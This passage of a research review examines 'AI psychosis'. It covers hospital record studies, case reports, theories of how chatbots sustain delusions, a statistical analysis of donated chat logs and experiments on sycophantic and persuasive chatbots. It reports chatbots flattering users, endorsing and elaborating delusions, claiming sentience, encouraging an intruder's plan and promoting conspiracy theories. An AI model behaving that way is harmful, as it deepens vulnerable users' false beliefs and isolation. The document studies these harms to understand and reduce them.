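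This argument is strongest for a delusion that is already firmly held. In a first episode, the belief may still be forming, and agreement could help entrench it. Agreement can also affect what someone does about a belief they already hold. Torous mentions a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot encouraged his plan. A good therapist wouldn't flatly contradict the patient in any case. Carlbring and Andersson describe therapy as a balance of support and gentle confrontation, and Sheffield suggests validating patients' experience so that they begin to rely on clinicians and family instead of AI.

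### The Vanderbilt records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee saw more patients arriving with delusions about AI. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the hospital's records for these patients and published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. According to the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the researchers searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and kept patients with a primary diagnosis involving psychosis, and three raters read the notes. Of the 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, 73 met the criteria. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, gives the first-episode figure for patients whose chatbot use seemed neutral.

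| Group | Patients | In a first episode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 28 | 61% |
| Neutral chatbot use | 17 | 18% |
| Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 29% |

The bottom row supports the sceptics' view. The number of patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use was the same as the number who had psychosis linked to a chatbot.

The first-episode figures seem to support the other side. Both of the upper groups used chatbots, but first episodes were far more common among those whose use seemed harmful, which suggests that the risk is higher in early psychosis. However, 18% of 17 patients is only three people. Doctors may also have been more likely to suspect the chatbot when a patient had no earlier episodes to explain the new one.

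Bergson and colleagues also point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o in May 2024. That period made up about 57% of the study, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. The excess needn't be due to the model, though, because chatbot use was growing and doctors were hearing more about the problem. Only 15 of the 28 cases matched the search term "ChatGPT".

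### Why 0.013% is not the prevalence

Twenty-eight patients out of 215,712 is 0.013%, or about one in 7,700. The true number is probably higher because, as Lee notes, a doctor who doesn't ask about chatbots may have nothing to write down. The count also leaves out people who never went to the hospital and people whose mood worsened without psychosis. The 215,712 patients include many who may never have used a chatbot.

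A different denominator gives a very different answer. Of the 45 patients with psychosis and recorded chatbot use, the raters linked the psychosis to chatbot use in 28, or 62%. This surely overestimates the risk, because doctors have more reason to record chatbot use when it looks harmful. The raters may also have made mistakes in either direction, since nobody has clinically validated their rating system. Developers' prevalence figures come from messages instead of medical notes and have different gaps.

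Danish researchers had the same difficulty. In Aarhus University's *New research*, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard describes how his group searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients (0.07%) whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them. That rate is about five times Vanderbilt's, but it includes suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and other problems. Only 11 of the 38 cases involved delusions. Those 11 are 0.02% of all the patients, which is much closer to Vanderbilt's figure.

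Østergaard calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg". Mentions of harmful use rose over the study period, but he thinks this was partly because staff became more aware of chatbots, so a rising count doesn't have to mean more cases. Shah and Morrin recommend asking patients which models they use, how often and for what. If every clinic did this, later counts would be easier to interpret.

But better counting won't establish causation. Østergaard believes that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness, yet his group stresses that its study doesn't document a causal link. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, likewise concludes that the published reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

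### What an amplifier does

The Vanderbilt raters also classified the chatbot's role, using four categories from Torous and two others. A catalyst triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it, while an amplifier worsens existing symptoms. A co-author helps develop a harmful story over time, and an object is what the delusion is about. The raters counted 18 amplifiers (64%), six objects and only three catalysts.

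A sceptic would see the 18 amplifier cases as people who were already ill, while someone worried about chatbots would see people whom a chatbot made worse. Both descriptions can be true of the same patient, because an underlying vulnerability doesn't make a trigger irrelevant. The Michigan psychiatrist Stephan Taylor observes that psychosis often starts after a triggering event, such as a breakup or taking a strong drug, in someone who is already vulnerable.

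Torous's examples show how much the difference matters. He imagines a person developing schizophrenia who decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Without the chatbot, the schizophrenia would probably develop anyway. He also imagines a patient who is managing a mental illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them awake all night. That chatbot is an amplifier, and without it the patient might have stayed well. A doctor's note that a chatbot "worsened symptoms" rarely shows how the patient would have done without it.

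The categories may also make catalysts look rarer than they are. Torous reserves "amplifier" for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. But only 11 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients were past their first episode, so at least seven of the 18 amplifier cases were first episodes. The raters must have counted early symptoms of the same episode as a pre-existing condition. Psychosis often begins with mild, ambiguous signs, so a rater who looks for signs from before the chatbot use will often find them.

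### The woman who looked for her brother

*You're Not Crazy*, by Joseph Pierre and three colleagues, draws on a patient's chat logs, which the record studies mostly lacked. The patient, called Ms. A, was a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. She took the antidepressant venlafaxine and, for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never been psychotic. After losing 36 hours of sleep on call, she started using GPT-4o and asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

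She spent another sleepless night pressing ChatGPT to "unlock" information about her brother, and told it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it assured her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her.

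Doctors gave her antipsychotics and a sedative for sleep, withheld the stimulant and reduced the antidepressant, and she recovered within a week. Once she was home, her outpatient psychiatrist reversed the drug changes and she returned to ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5. She found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after sleeping little because of air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone, and she spent three more days in hospital.

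Pierre and colleagues concede that the second episode supports the sceptics. Ms. A had lost sleep and was taking the stimulant both times, but the second time her delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, so her illness could evidently return without it. Still, the later delusion repeated a theme that ChatGPT had helped her develop, so the two episodes aren't independent. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the earlier logs that the chatbot played a "facilitating or mediating role", which television did not play in older delusions. Ms. A was sleepless and raised the question herself, but ChatGPT responded with plausible details and reassurance. It is impossible to say whether different replies that night would have kept her out of hospital.

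López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. The comparison could show whether symptoms began before heavy chatbot use. Statistical tests on the logs can also check whether the user and the chatbot influence each other or only one influences the other.

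Danish psychiatrists have described a case with fewer competing explanations, that of a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the next few weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently encouraged him, and he was admitted to a closed ward with mania. He had taken no drugs, and his smartwatch showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night. His psychiatrists agree with him that the episode would not have happened without ChatGPT. A sceptic can answer that he was under strain, with a thesis to finish and seriously ill relatives, and that a first manic episode at that age often comes without warning.

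### Thinking with a chatbot

The philosopher Lucy Osler accepts neither the view that the delusion comes from the user alone nor the view that it comes from two parties, as in folie à deux. In *Hallucinating with AI*, she starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that a person's thinking can extend into the tools they rely on. For example, someone with a failing memory who writes everything in a notebook does part of their remembering on paper. Similarly, a person who routinely uses a chatbot to think, remember and make sense of their life may form a delusion partly through the chatbot, even if the chatbot has no beliefs of its own.

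The chatbot can introduce the error, or it can affirm and elaborate a delusion the user already had, as Osler thinks happened with the Windsor Castle intruder. Unlike a notebook, it seems like another person, so its contributions can feel like someone else's agreement.

If a delusion depends on the chatbot in this way, losing the chatbot should weaken it, just as losing the notebook would damage the owner's memory. If a patient still held the belief in full detail and with equal conviction after weeks without a chatbot, that would count against the account, at least as a description of what was sustaining the belief. A chat log in which the user supplied all the ideas and the chatbot only rephrased them would also count against it. If the belief faded, that would be less informative, because the folie à deux comparison predicts that too.

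### The double bind

Brosnahan and Lipińska think that user and chatbot share only the form of a relationship. They agree with the sceptics that chatbots aren't the primary cause of psychosis, but they don't think individual vulnerability explains why the reported conversations are so alike. They use the double bind, an idea from a 1956 paper by the anthropologist Gregory Bateson and colleagues, to explain why users stay in a conversation they have doubts about. Their example is a parent who asks a child for a hug while seeming cold and withdrawn. The child can't respond to the words without ignoring the coldness, or to the coldness without refusing the request, and walking away feels like losing the parent.

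On their account, a chatbot's attentive wording encourages users to trust it, even though it tells them in disclaimers that there is no one to trust. When a user asks about this, the chatbot repeats the disclaimer in the same attentive tone, so the doubt doesn't lead the user to leave the conversation. They argue that a chatbot's disagreement has little force for such a user because the chatbot, unlike a friend, risks nothing by objecting.

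Brosnahan and Lipińska don't name a result that would refute their account, but they name three conditions that together favour delusion: fluent conversation, unresolved doubt about what the chatbot is, and emotional investment. If many users spiralled with one of these missing, that would count against their account. Allan Brooks, whose case already fits the account poorly, may be an example, and Gemini talked him out of his theory with nothing at stake. Brosnahan and Lipińska could reply that they mean delusions about the relationship, but then their account would cover fewer spirals.

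An experiment could test the idea more directly by comparing two equally agreeable chatbots, one that writes warmly in the first person and one that writes like a reference book. If users became just as convinced of false beliefs with the impersonal one, and found it just as hard to stop, the illusion of a relationship could not be the main cause.

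## Does influence run both ways in real conversations?

Some sceptics think chatbots only echo their users. If they are right, someone who has read a user's earlier messages should be no better at predicting the next one after also reading the chatbot's replies. A team based mainly at Stanford University tested this on real conversations donated by people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them.

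### Nineteen people and 390,000 messages

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Jared Moore and 13 colleagues, describes the logs, which come from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Some answered a survey the team advertised, and others came through the Human Line or journalists. Together they supplied 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067. The model is unknown for nearly half of the people. Where it is known, 81% of the messages come from chats with GPT-4o and 12% from chats with GPT-5.

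Nine of the logs involve pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of faster-than-light travel, and nine involve discussions of whether the AI is sentient. One person was writing a screenplay with the chatbot and fell in love with a character in it. Another died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

One person's conversations account for 31% of all the messages, while the five shortest logs together make up less than 1%. The team also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the collection has no cases in which a chatbot praised a strange idea and the user then dropped it.

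### What the chatbots wrote

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, yes-or-no labels for what a message does. They then had a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, read every message along with the three before it and score how well each code fitted. To check the labels, they coded 20 messages per code themselves, with three people reading each message. The table gives some of the results, with shares averaged across the 19 people. The last column shows how many of the judge model's positive labels most of the human coders agreed with.

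| What the message does | Share of that side's messages | Labels confirmed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

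The 37.5% figure for grand significance is probably much too high. The code is meant for claims of historic, cosmic or spiritual importance, such as telling a user that they have begun a new age of consciousness. If only 4 in 13 positive labels are right, the true share is nearer 12%. Thirteen labels are too few for a firm correction, and the human coders often disagreed about this code. The figures for praise and for claims of sentience are more reliable.

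After a person or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. After a chatbot claimed or implied sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. Romance may keep people talking, but people who talk for hours may also be more likely to end up in a romance. The calculation doesn't adjust for differences between people, so a few people with both long and romantic conversations could account for much of the difference.

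The chatbot was also 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest in the three messages after the user did. One would expect this in any romantic conversation, whoever started it. To separate one side's influence from the other's, an analysis has to account for what each side had already written.

### Predicting the next delusional message

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for influence in both directions in 390,447 messages from 19 people, using an idea that the economist Clive Granger published in 1969. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. Despite the name, this tests prediction, not causation. A falling barometer helps to predict rain, even for someone who knows how much it has rained lately, but it doesn't make the rain fall. Mehta and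 colleagues accept that an experiment would be better evidence, but they consider one unethical because it would mean trying to give people delusions.

They use "delusion" loosely, for any idea that is impossible or extremely implausible and that the writer seems to believe. Their model has four pathways of influence: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, from the user to the user's own later messages, and from the chatbot to its own later messages. Each pathway has a running total. Every delusional message adds 1 to the totals for the two pathways that start from its writer, and all other messages add nothing. The total then shrinks by a fixed proportion with each turn taken by the side under influence:

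new total = e^(−λ) × (old total + new delusional messages)

Here λ is the decay rate, and a higher λ means that influence fades faster. For a user's message, the model multiplies each of the two relevant totals by a strength, β, and adds the results to the user's baseline:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + β × total from the chatbot + β × total from the user

The two strengths differ. The equation for chatbot messages has the same form. Log-odds express a probability so that influences can be added together, and an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds. Each person has their own baseline and strengths, but the decay rates are the same for everyone. All totals return to zero when a new conversation begins.

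Mehta and colleagues then refitted the model without the pathway from chatbot to user, so that the chatbot could echo the user but never affect them. This version has three fewer parameters (the pathway's average strength, its variation between people, and its decay rate), and it fitted the logs clearly worse. The likelihood ratio statistic, a standard measure of the difference in fit, was 3,007.66. If the pathway had no effect, a value above 16.3 would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries.

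The large sample accounts for much of the statistic's size. Averaged over 180,921 user messages, the improvement means that the full model gave each message's actual label roughly 0.8% more probability than the reduced model did. Most user messages endorsed no delusion and were easy to predict anyway, so there was limited room to improve. The test is therefore strong evidence that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's, but not that they help much.

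### One delusional message, turn by turn

Mehta and colleagues conclude that users influence chatbots strongly but briefly, while chatbots influence users less strongly but for longer. On average, the strength of influence is 2.57 from user to chatbot and 1.27 from chatbot to user, and the decay rates are 1.48 and 0.87 per turn, respectively.

However, influence decays once before the next message, so no message receives the full 2.57. The chatbot's first reply after a delusional user message receives 2.57 × e^(−1.48), or 0.59. The user's first message after a delusional chatbot message receives 1.27 × e^(−0.87), or 0.53. The next table continues the calculation, in log-odds. Its last column adds up the influence of one delusional message on all later ones.

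| Pathway | First message | Second | Third | Sum over all later messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| User to chatbot | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Chatbot to user | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| User to own messages | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 3.00 |
| Chatbot to own messages | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 4.00 |

The user and the chatbot affect each other about equally at first. The curves for the two effects cross after about 1.2 turns, and from the second message on, the chatbot affects the user more than the user affects the chatbot.

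Even the small early lead for users is doubtful. Mehta and colleagues describe all four pathways as statistically significant, but their 95% confidence interval for the strength of the user's influence on the chatbot runs from −3.16 to 8.31, which includes zero. The sample is only 19 people, and the estimate varies widely between them. The interval for the chatbot's influence on the user, which sceptics doubt, is much narrower, from 0.98 to 1.55.

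Delusional chatbot messages modestly raise the probability that the user will write one. A user with the average baseline has a 5.4% chance of writing a delusional message when nothing delusional has come before. One delusional chatbot message raises this to 8.8%. If the chatbot endorsed the delusion in every reply, its direct influence would build up to a maximum of 0.92, which alone would raise the chance to about 12%. The user's own delusional messages could then raise it further.

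### Why the chatbot's own replies matter most

Chatbots' influence on themselves was the largest of the four, averaging 1.08 in log-odds across the logs. Users' influence on themselves averaged 0.39, chatbots' influence on users 0.38, and users' influence on chatbots 0.25. For about a quarter of the messages, the chatbot's earlier replies multiplied the odds of another delusional reply by more than seven.

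This is partly because the influence decays slowly. At a rate of 0.27, about three-quarters of it remains after each turn, so new delusional replies arrive before the effect of the old ones has worn off. Chatbots also endorsed delusions more often than users did, in 28.6% of their messages against 15.3%. Multiplying 28.6% by the sum of 4.00 in the table gives 1.14, close to the average that Mehta and colleagues report. The same calculation for users gives 0.46. Most of the gap between chatbots and users therefore comes from how often each endorses a delusion rather than how long the influence lasts. Part of the difference in frequency may only reflect message length, since a long reply has more room for a delusional sentence than a short question.

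In the model, a chatbot with the average baseline has a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion in a given reply if nothing delusional has come before. After one delusional reply of its own, the chance is 17%, and after a long unbroken run it is 81%, even without influence from the user. The chatbot can recover, but it needs several replies without the delusion. One such reply lowers the chance from 81% to 62%, and five in a row lower it to 18%.

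Mehta and colleagues attribute this to self-consistency. Training teaches a language model to continue a text plausibly, and a reply that contradicts the previous ten is usually a less plausible continuation. This fits Allan Brooks's case, in which ChatGPT cited its own earlier claims as proof. It also suggests a different remedy from reducing sycophancy. Developers would have to make sure a chatbot can change course after giving a bad reply, and Mehta and colleagues recommend testing for this.

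But because of how messages are labeled, some of the user's influence may be attributed to the chatbot. A user who writes "go on" or "what does that mean for me?" is asking for more of the same but endorses nothing, so the message adds nothing to the user's total. When the chatbot then gives another delusional reply, the model can attribute that reply only to the chatbot's earlier ones.

### What else could produce the pattern

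The simplest alternative explanation is the topic of conversation. A user and a chatbot discussing a theory of faster-than-light travel will both write messages that endorse it, and both will stop when the conversation turns to dinner. A delusional message from one side then predicts a delusional message from the other, even if neither changes the other's mind. The model partly accounts for this by including each side's own past messages, but it doesn't measure the topic.

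An unrecorded worsening of the user's condition could have the same effect over a longer period. *The Sensitivity of Trivariate Granger Causality to Test Criteria and Data Errors* (2019) uses the term "spurious causality" for a link that appears only because the analysis omits another variable. Suppose a user is becoming manic and writes more delusional messages, which the chatbot echoes. The chatbot's messages then indicate how ill the user is, so they help predict the user's next message without affecting it.

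The model can't easily rule this out because it gives each person a single baseline for the whole log, and the logs with dates cover between 346 and 1,006 days. Someone who was well in spring and ill by summer gets a baseline that averages the two. The effect of a user's earlier messages on their later ones can absorb some of the change, but only within a conversation. Each new chat starts again from that average. A stricter test would let each person's baseline change from week to week. If the chatbot's messages still helped to predict the user's, illness would be a less convincing explanation.

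Errors in the labels are another problem. Judged against the human coders' labels, two-thirds of the user messages that the judge model labelled delusional were delusional (a precision of 0.67), and the model found four-fifths of the delusional ones (a recall of 0.80). Both figures come from only 20 messages. Random errors can weaken a link, and *Mitigating the effects of measurement noise on Granger causality* (2007) shows mathematically that they can also create an apparent link where none exists.

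Suppose a user states a delusion and the judge model misses it. The chatbot repeats the idea, and this time the judge model catches it. If the user returns to the idea in the next message, the labels will make it look as though the chatbot raised it first. The more faithfully a chatbot echoes its user, the more often its replies will reflect delusions that the judge model missed in the user's messages. So a chatbot that only echoed its user could still seem to influence them.

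The decay rates also call for caution, because they may not show how quickly influence fades in other people's conversations. Their confidence intervals are very narrow, for instance 0.85 to 0.89 for chatbot to user, but the model fits the same rates to everyone, and the person who supplied 31% of the messages probably had a large effect on them.

### How far this answers the sceptics

The comparison is evidence against the simplest sceptical view, that a chatbot's replies make no difference to what the user writes next. It is consistent with another sceptical view, that illness drives both sides of the conversation, because the chatbot's messages would then also help to predict the user's.

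The logs also don't show who was already vulnerable. They contain few formal diagnoses, but in 15 of the 19 logs the judge model found at least five messages in which the user mentioned having a mental disorder. This label includes self-diagnosis and past depression, and the human coders confirmed only 6 of 10 such labels.

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports that people had sent to the Human Line, a group for those harmed by chatbots, about themselves or someone close to them. Of these, 32.4% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis and 5.9% a psychotic disorder. Among the 95 people who wrote about themselves, the figures were 54.7% and 8.4%. The form for relatives and friends didn't ask about diagnoses, so the overall figures are probably too low. The reports suggest that many of these people had a history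 of mental illness, which supports the sceptics on vulnerability. But few seem to have been psychotic before, so the reports don't suggest that most cases were relapses of a known psychosis. Nobody verified the reports, and people who join such a group may differ from others who become ill.

Influence in both directions also appears among people who volunteered for reasons other than harm. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people from 52 countries talk to several chatbots about their values, a controversy, their emotional wellbeing or anything they liked. A judge model scored both sides for sycophancy, which for users meant excessive praise, unwarranted agreement or fishing for validation. Among the 505 participants whose conversations were long enough, a one-point rise in the chatbot's score predicted a 0.057-point rise in the user's next score, and a one-point rise in the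 user's score predicted a 0.151-point rise in the chatbot's next score.

These effects are small. With effects this size in the toy equations, sycophancy would grow only if each side kept about 91% of its own level from one turn to the next. In Dohnány and colleagues' simulation, 59% was enough. Kirk and colleagues measured flattery in short conversations, not delusions in long ones, so we can't tell from their figures how strong the loop is in a spiral. But the figures make it less likely that chatbots influence only people who are already ill.

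All of these analyses measure what people write. A man with a fixed delusion may mention it more often to a listener who takes it up, without becoming any more convinced. We can't tell from the donated logs whether the 19 people believed more strongly or only talked more, because nobody asked them during their conversations how sure they were. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test for newer models that uses transcripts from 18 people who had been through spirals, also scores what the chatbot writes. To find out whether replies change a belief, researchers have to vary the replies and ask people what they think.

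## Do chatbot replies change what people believe and feel?

The experiment closest to a complete feedback loop didn't involve a chatbot. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. People answered "more sad" 53% of the time, although exactly half of the sets were.

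### A small bias that grew

Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad. The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were also inconsistent. When a network can't predict individual answers well, it becomes more accurate by choosing the more common one more often. The network showed a bias of exactly 3 points when they trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "sad", but it classified every set as sad when they trained it on random answers with the same slight bias.

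A new group of 50 people then did the task with the network. In each round, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they called 49.9% of sets sad. Over 300 rounds with it, they averaged 56.3%, and they reached 61.4% in the last 50 rounds. These figures count only the answers people gave before they saw the network's, so people had learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

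When participants were partnered with other people instead of the network, their bias hardly grew. But these partners were less biased than the network, calling about 55% of sets sad, so the comparison wasn't quite fair. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more versions in which they misled participants about who the partner was.

| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | Rise in "sad" answers (points) |
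|---|---|---:|
| Network | AI | 6.4 |
| Network | Person | 3.9 |
| People | AI | 2.5 |
| People | Person | 0.9 (not significant) |

The network's stronger bias and its reputation as a machine both seem to have contributed. People also misjudged how much programs influenced them. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving right. A program that overstated the share shifted their estimates about as much as an accurate program improved them, but they thought the accurate one had influenced them more. If chatbot users are similar, asking them whether a chatbot has changed their views will miss some of the change.

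The faces experiment supports only part of the feedback account, the claim that repeated contact with a biased system can change how people judge things for themselves, and that the change can grow. It did not test a complete loop, because the people who became more biased were not the people whose answers had trained the network. The network also did not adapt to the person using it, as a chatbot does, and participants had little at stake in judging a face for half a second.

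### Agreement about politics

In a spiral, the chatbot usually agrees with the user's view. Rathje, Ye and colleagues tested the effect of such agreement in three experiments with 3,285 people (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot had no special instructions for one group, validated a second group's views on gun control, and questioned a third group's views on it. A control group talked with the chatbot about cats and dogs.

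The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones had the opposite effect. After talking to a validating chatbot, people also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased.

To separate the effects of facts and validation, the third experiment used some chatbots that supplied facts for one side and others that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. This suggests that a sycophantic chatbot changes beliefs mainly through the evidence it selects, as in the Bayesian model.

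*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* contradicts part of this. Here too, researchers told an AI to strengthen people's political views, weaken them or talk about something else. The weakening conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that the strengthening conversations raised it. The two studies therefore disagree on whether an AI strengthens beliefs when told to, and a spiral depends on that strengthening. One possible reason for the disagreement is that people who are already confident have little room to move up a rating scale, which would make any strengthening hard to detect.

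### Agreement about personal conflicts

People may be easier to sway about their own behaviour than about gun control. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 Americans discuss a real past conflict with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On a scale from 1 to 7, people whose chatbot endorsed their actions felt 1.04 points more in the right than those whose chatbot disapproved, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

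The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined being in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. People who read an endorsement and people who read disapproval differed by 2.04 and 1.53 points in their sense of being right, and by 1.45 and 1.03 in their willingness to make amends. Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault when writing to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

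One of the experiments also varied the reply's style, and a warm, human-like reply affected people's judgement of the conflict no more than a neutral, machine-like one. This is some evidence against Brosnahan and Lipińska's view that the illusion of a relationship is what draws users in, though a single reply about an imagined conflict gives such an illusion little time to form. Another experiment told some people that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The second group trusted the source less, but the reply influenced them just as much. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment the AI label did make a difference, perhaps because people expect a machine to be better than they are at averaging faces.

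The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often read neutral replies as approval, so they compared only endorsement with disapproval. The 1.04-point gap could have arisen because endorsement made people surer of themselves, because disapproval made them less sure, or both. If AI weakens confidence more easily than it strengthens it, much of the gap may have come from the disapproving chatbot. The gap is still useful to a developer choosing between the two chatbots, but explaining a spiral requires knowing how much endorsement alone can raise someone's confidence.

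People whose views the chatbot endorsed rated its replies as better and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their own view. Repeated use turns a single biased reply into a loop, so their preference for endorsement may matter as much as the change in judgement.

### A slower loop through loneliness

A user who keeps returning to a chatbot may end up seeing less of other people. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. At any one time, 26% to 30% were using chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended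 to use chatbots more four months later, and those whose use had increased tended to feel more isolated by the next survey.

This is the pattern one would expect from a feedback loop that takes months instead of minutes. But the evidence for the second half of the loop, from chatbot use to isolation, is weaker. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but heavier use didn't predict less connection later. Folk and Dunn took into account major life events such as breakups and house moves, but they didn't assign anyone to use a chatbot, so something they didn't measure, such as deepening depression, could have increased both isolation and chatbot use. They call their analyses exploratory and advise caution.

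Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom donated their chat transcripts. Among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, heavy users tended to have lower well-being, especially if they had come to the platform for companionship. Users who felt proud of their chatbot use or found it meaningful tended to do well. The researchers suspect a vicious circle in which people with few contacts turn to a companion chatbot and then have even less contact with people. But a correlation like this would also appear if lonely people were unhappier to begin with.

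Isolation matters for false beliefs as well as for mood, because other people can dispute those beliefs. A partner may point out that a theory makes no sense, or notice that the user has stopped sleeping. A chatbot could weaken these relationships without criticising anyone. If it assures a user that they were right in a quarrel with a friend, the user may not apologise and the friend may stop calling. Cheng and colleagues measured only what people wrote and intended just after the conversation, so the later effects on the friendship are a guess.

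The toy equations show how much isolation could matter. In them, the user keeps 0.8 of their conviction from one turn to the next, and some of the loss could stand for doubts that friends raise. With mutual influence of c = 0.15, conviction fades by 5% a turn. If the user loses touch with those friends and keeps 0.9 instead, while the chatbot stays the same, the multiplier becomes 0.85 + √(0.05² + 0.15²), or about 1.008, so conviction slowly grows. Losing sceptical friends could therefore make a previously harmless chatbot harmful to the same person.

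Friends help in this way only if they disagree. Losing touch with the friends who encouraged Allan Brooks might have done him good.

### Talking people out of false beliefs

A chatbot can also change people's beliefs by disagreeing with them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. A chatbot then argued against the theory, addressing those reasons. In one experiment with 903 people, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a fall of 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated topic with the chatbot. Of those who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% in the control group. The experiment confirmed a result the same researchers published in 2024.

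They also ran an experiment with 1,290 people to find out which features of the conversation mattered. The table shows the results for the main variations.

| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---:|
| None | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
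| Chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. As in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, factual content accounted for most of the effect. The effect also didn't require a back-and-forth conversation, since a single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points in the experiment with the control group.

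*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested beliefs newer than these, in the immediate aftermath of two crises. Chatbot conversations averaging seven minutes reduced both belief in the theories and suspicion of a cover-up. But in one of the two experiments, people who had had these conversations were just as prone to conspiracy theories about a later mass shooting, so a chatbot may be able to correct a belief without changing the habit of thought behind it.

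The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue for such theories, and also tested a version without its safeguards on 1,092 people who were unsure about a theory. Belief rose by 13.6 points when this version argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, but the difference in size was not statistically significant. More people moved at least 40 points towards disbelief (16%) than towards belief (7%). People rated the chatbot as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory.

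Afterwards, the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation corrected the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. That is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes, so it doesn't show how easily people would give up a belief they had defended to their families for weeks.

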